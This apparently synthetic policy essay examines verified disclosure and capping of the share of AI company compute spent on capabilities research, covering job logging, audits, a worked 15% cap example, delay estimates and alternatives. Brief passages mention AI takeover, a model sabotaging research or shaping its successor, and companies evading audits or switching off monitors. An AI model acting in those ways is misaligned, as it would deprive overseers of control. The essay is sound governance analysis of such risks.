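Attention should move towards misuse if open-weight models come within a month or two of the frontier, or if investigators find that AI gave an amateur the abilities of an expert in a serious biological or cyber attack. If injuries and losses per million users of AI products rise, more consumer investigators would be needed, even if every research agent were behaving perfectly.

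## Publishing and capping the share of compute spent on AI research

Evaluators inside a company can check particular training runs and monitors. Outsiders could track how hard the company is working to make AI more capable by using a simpler figure, the share of its chips doing that work. If a company moves a fifth of its chips from serving customers to running experiments, the change appears in its own records within days, but any resulting model may not reach the public for months.

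Such figures became more important in autumn 2026, when several AI company leaders called for "pacing", or deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would involve and that many of the mechanisms for it are flawed. A cap on the share of compute spent on AI research is one of the few proposals detailed enough to test.

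### Why count compute

Compute is easier to measure than ideas. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI notes that inspectors can measure a chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips, and that only a few companies have enough chips to matter. It treats the amount and allocation of compute as things outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

Compute allocation is one of three measures that Anthropic proposes AI companies publish. According to Wheatley, it shows where developers are concentrating their efforts and how this changes over time. Anthropic thinks it could become "a critical lever in a future pacing effort". EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed two rules as examples, one reserving compute for safety work and the other limiting the share that AI research agents may use. Anthropic didn't set a ceiling on its own total compute.

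Shares can mislead if a company publishes them without totals. OpenAI's research share fell from 74% to about half in 2025, while its research compute roughly tripled. Anyone who saw only the percentages would have thought OpenAI was cutting back on research. A useful report would also give chip-hours, although companies may object that rivals could then work out their capacity.

### From chip logs to a published share

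Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published the most detailed procedure in November 2026. They call it Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

The company begins by logging every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For research jobs, the entry also links to the code and data, and to any agent that started the job, so an auditor can trace an experiment back through a chain of agents. For customer jobs, the company logs the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether it later trains on the exchange. It keeps no transcript if it has promised the customer not to store any data.

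AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. Spare chips, chips that are down and racks not yet in use count as idle.

Next, the company converts all its chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose research uses 10,000 H100s and customers use 10,000 TPUv7s, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Research has half of the chips but only 30% of the H100-equivalents. Larsen and Dean would have the company publish its conversion ratios, which matters because a conversion based on memory speed would give research a different share.

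The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its outside auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, sampled at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute classed this way actually went to capabilities work, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. The auditor verifies the whole disclosure because a company could describe a project misleadingly.

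### What a cap would change

Larsen and Dean illustrate a cap with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company trains on | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
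| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed chips go to serving customers. Compute for the classifiers grows in proportion to customer use because there are more requests to screen, and compute for non-capabilities research nearly triples.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use it to establish something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

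A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% reduces research compute 4.4-fold. If the company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, research compute will return to its old level in about 15 months. It would take 16 months at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's compute spending, and 13 months at the rate it estimates for Anthropic's. While the cap lasts, research compute grows as fast as before but stays about 15 months behind where it would have been without the cap.

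A percentage cap therefore differs from a slowdown in compute growth. A company under a 15% cap would see one large drop in research compute, followed by growth at the usual rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a slowdown in growth. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. The model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which rules out a software-only explosion.

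The 15-month figure also treats compute as the only input to research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, a 4.4-fold cut in compute would make progress about half as fast. If an explosion were six months away when the cap began, half-speed progress would delay it by six months rather than a year. The cut would have a larger effect if agents did most of the research, because the company would have fewer chips to run them on.

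Tadepalli's main argument is that as AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests. The size of the slowdown depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which is still uncertain.

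The same cap would affect a company more if it had been putting a larger share of its compute into research. A 15% cap is equivalent to about 12 months of growth for a company that starts at 50%, as OpenAI would have in 2025, and about nine months for one that starts at 38%, the lower estimate for Anthropic in 2026.

Experiments would probably be cut by more than the 4.4-fold average. If the invented company had been putting a tenth of its research compute into final training runs, roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2024, and kept that amount unchanged, those runs would use 6.6 of the 15 percentage points left for research. Experiments and other research would fall from 59.4% of the company's total compute to 8.4%, a sevenfold cut. The company could keep releasing large models for a while, but it would have far fewer new ideas to put into them.

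### Safety work that improves capabilities

Much research is both safety and capabilities work. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes the agent more useful for building the next model. Larsen and Dean count such a project as capabilities work. They acknowledge many borderline cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work the cap doesn't cover.

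This strict rule closes a loophole, but it discourages some valuable safety research. Under a 15% cap, a safety team has to compete for chips with the people training the next model if its work might improve the product, but not if its work has no commercial use. Some safety problems can be studied only on the newest models, in ways that also teach researchers how to improve those models. A company could protect such projects without raising the cap by setting aside part of the capped share for them.

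### Whether outsiders could trust the figures

A company under a cap has a strong reason to misreport, and it could evade an audit by running capabilities work on compute the auditor doesn't see or by labelling that work as something else. Larsen and Dean think their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that auditors could use additional measures to hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them.

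The practical effect depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than it reported. By the calculation above, the delay would shrink from 15 months to about 11.5. If it is 6% of the reported research compute, the effect would be negligible. An error of six percentage points would matter much more under a tight cap, since a company limited to 5% could more than double its research compute without being caught.

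Larsen and Dean also want misreporting to carry a legal penalty. The disclosures could start as part of the safety plan that California already requires and later move into financial filings or a regulation with real penalties. Executives might still lie, and employees might hide work from them. But a chief executive who has to sign the figures has a reason to check them first, so Larsen and Dean expect companies to do much of the verification themselves.

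That may be enough for American companies with auditors on site, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, would probably not suffice between rival states. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reports in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, but better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

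### Extra revenue and uncapped rivals

A company that moves chips to serving customers will earn more and can spend the money on more chips. In the invented example, compute for customers rises about 2.5-fold. If revenue rose as much and the company expanded its total compute in proportion, capabilities work would get 20% of a fleet 2.5 times as large, or about three quarters of the compute it had before the cap.

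This is an extreme case. To sell 2.5 times as much, the company would probably have to lower its prices, and recent spending suggests that customers don't always buy much more when tokens get cheaper. A chip shortage weakens the objection further. When memory and packaging limit production, capped companies with more money can outbid other buyers, but together they can't buy more chips than manufacturers can produce. The objection is stronger over several years, because higher revenue would lead manufacturers to build more factories.

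Companies outside the cap are a more immediate problem, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals the lead and gains the world little time. Larsen and Dean reply that verified disclosures let each company see whether the others are holding back, which could encourage more of them to join. Although disclosures would help companies that want to slow down but don't trust their competitors, they wouldn't persuade a company that simply wants to win, so a lasting cap would probably have to be required by law.

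American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China put half of its compute into R&D and the United States matched that amount, the United States would still have about 17 times as much left for deployment. Parrack also estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

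A 15% cap would use up all of that second advantage. Suppose both labs started with 66% of their compute in research and only the American lab accepted the cap. The American lab would have about 80% as much research compute as the Chinese lab, and would need a cap of about 19% to stay level. If the Chinese lab put only half of its compute into research, a 15% cap would leave the two roughly equal. Parrack's argument therefore supports a limit that Congress can adjust in response to rivals more than it supports a fixed 15%.

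A slower pace might set the leaders back less than these numbers imply. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier company might lose less time to such setbacks. He also points out that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model or copy its outputs, and a company that slows down has more time to improve its security.

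### Other ways to slow research

Legislators could instead limit the compute used to train any one model. This limit is easier to define, but training compute has become a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that some kinds of later training add far more capability per unit of compute than others, and that tools make a model more capable. It also noted that companies spend compute on methods outside the usual training stages, such as having one model learn from another.

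Training limits also do not restrict experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that this would create a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that companies have found but not yet used. If a rule delayed a company's next large training run by a year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the company would get the threefold gain all at once when the run went ahead. Until then, a spy could steal the unused methods, or they could spread to companies that face no such rule.

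A third approach is to keep the newest models out of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August 2026 that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for this work. This would lengthen the period in which AI overtakes people at research, and delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. Researchers could still run as many experiments as they liked, so the rule would do less to slow progress while people still did most of the research.

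elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare the two policies. These are the usernames of Lifland and Dean, who favour compute caps, so theirs is not a neutral comparison. They rate a cap as about as good as a delay or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. The cap would slow research immediately, while the delay would have more lasting benefits. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block internal use of a model, mainly as part of a system in which companies must first assess its risks.

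Lifland's best argument for disclosures is that nearly all these rules depend on them. To enforce a nine-month delay, an auditor has to know that no research job is using a newer model, which requires a record of every job. A limit on training runs requires proof that no unrecorded data centre is training a model. Safety rules such as compulsory monitoring are weak if a company can switch the monitor off on chips nobody inspects. Companies can therefore start keeping these records before anyone agrees on what to restrict.

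A limit could also apply to the amount of research compute rather than its share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute, with a progressive tax below it. It argues that token taxes, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training all have significant drawbacks. A token tax, for instance, would make AI more expensive for customers even though serving them doesn't advance the frontier.

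With an absolute cap, research compute stops growing once a company reaches the limit. By contrast, a company that can spend up to 15% of its compute on research can do more every year by buying more chips, and one with ten times the compute of a rival can do ten times the research. But an absolute cap needs frequent revision. If legislators set it too low, it stops useful work, and if they set it high enough to last several years, it may not restrict anyone at first.

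Instead of limiting research, a rule could reserve compute for another use, such as safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In his economic model, a regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. If finishing the development of advanced AI would greatly improve what customers get, the regulator does better to take the compute from customers. If the improvement would be smaller, capabilities research should give up some compute too.

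In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk he assumes at full speed. Among the rules he tested, also cutting capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. This is limited evidence against a research cap, because Gan's regulator isn't allowed to delay capabilities for long and the results don't cover longer delays. They also depend on how quickly safety research turns compute into knowledge, which nobody has measured well. Gan finds that promising a fixed share for safety in advance has little downside unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That overlap also makes a cap hard to apply.

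Reserving 1% of an AI company's computing power for universities could make a large difference to public science. At the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI's computing power was equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, more than three times the capacity of Britain's Isambard-AI. But the reserve would hardly slow AI research, and the company could take all of it from the computing power that serves customers.

Instead of applying a limit from the start, IFP, a Washington think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the policy would give it incentives to move resources into spreading the benefits of AI or making further automation safer. This avoids slowing useful research over a danger that may not appear. But a company whose pace of research is doubling could go from harmless to dangerous while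 officials were still deciding whether it had crossed a threshold. And if the company hadn't been keeping logs, an auditor couldn't recreate two years of them afterward.
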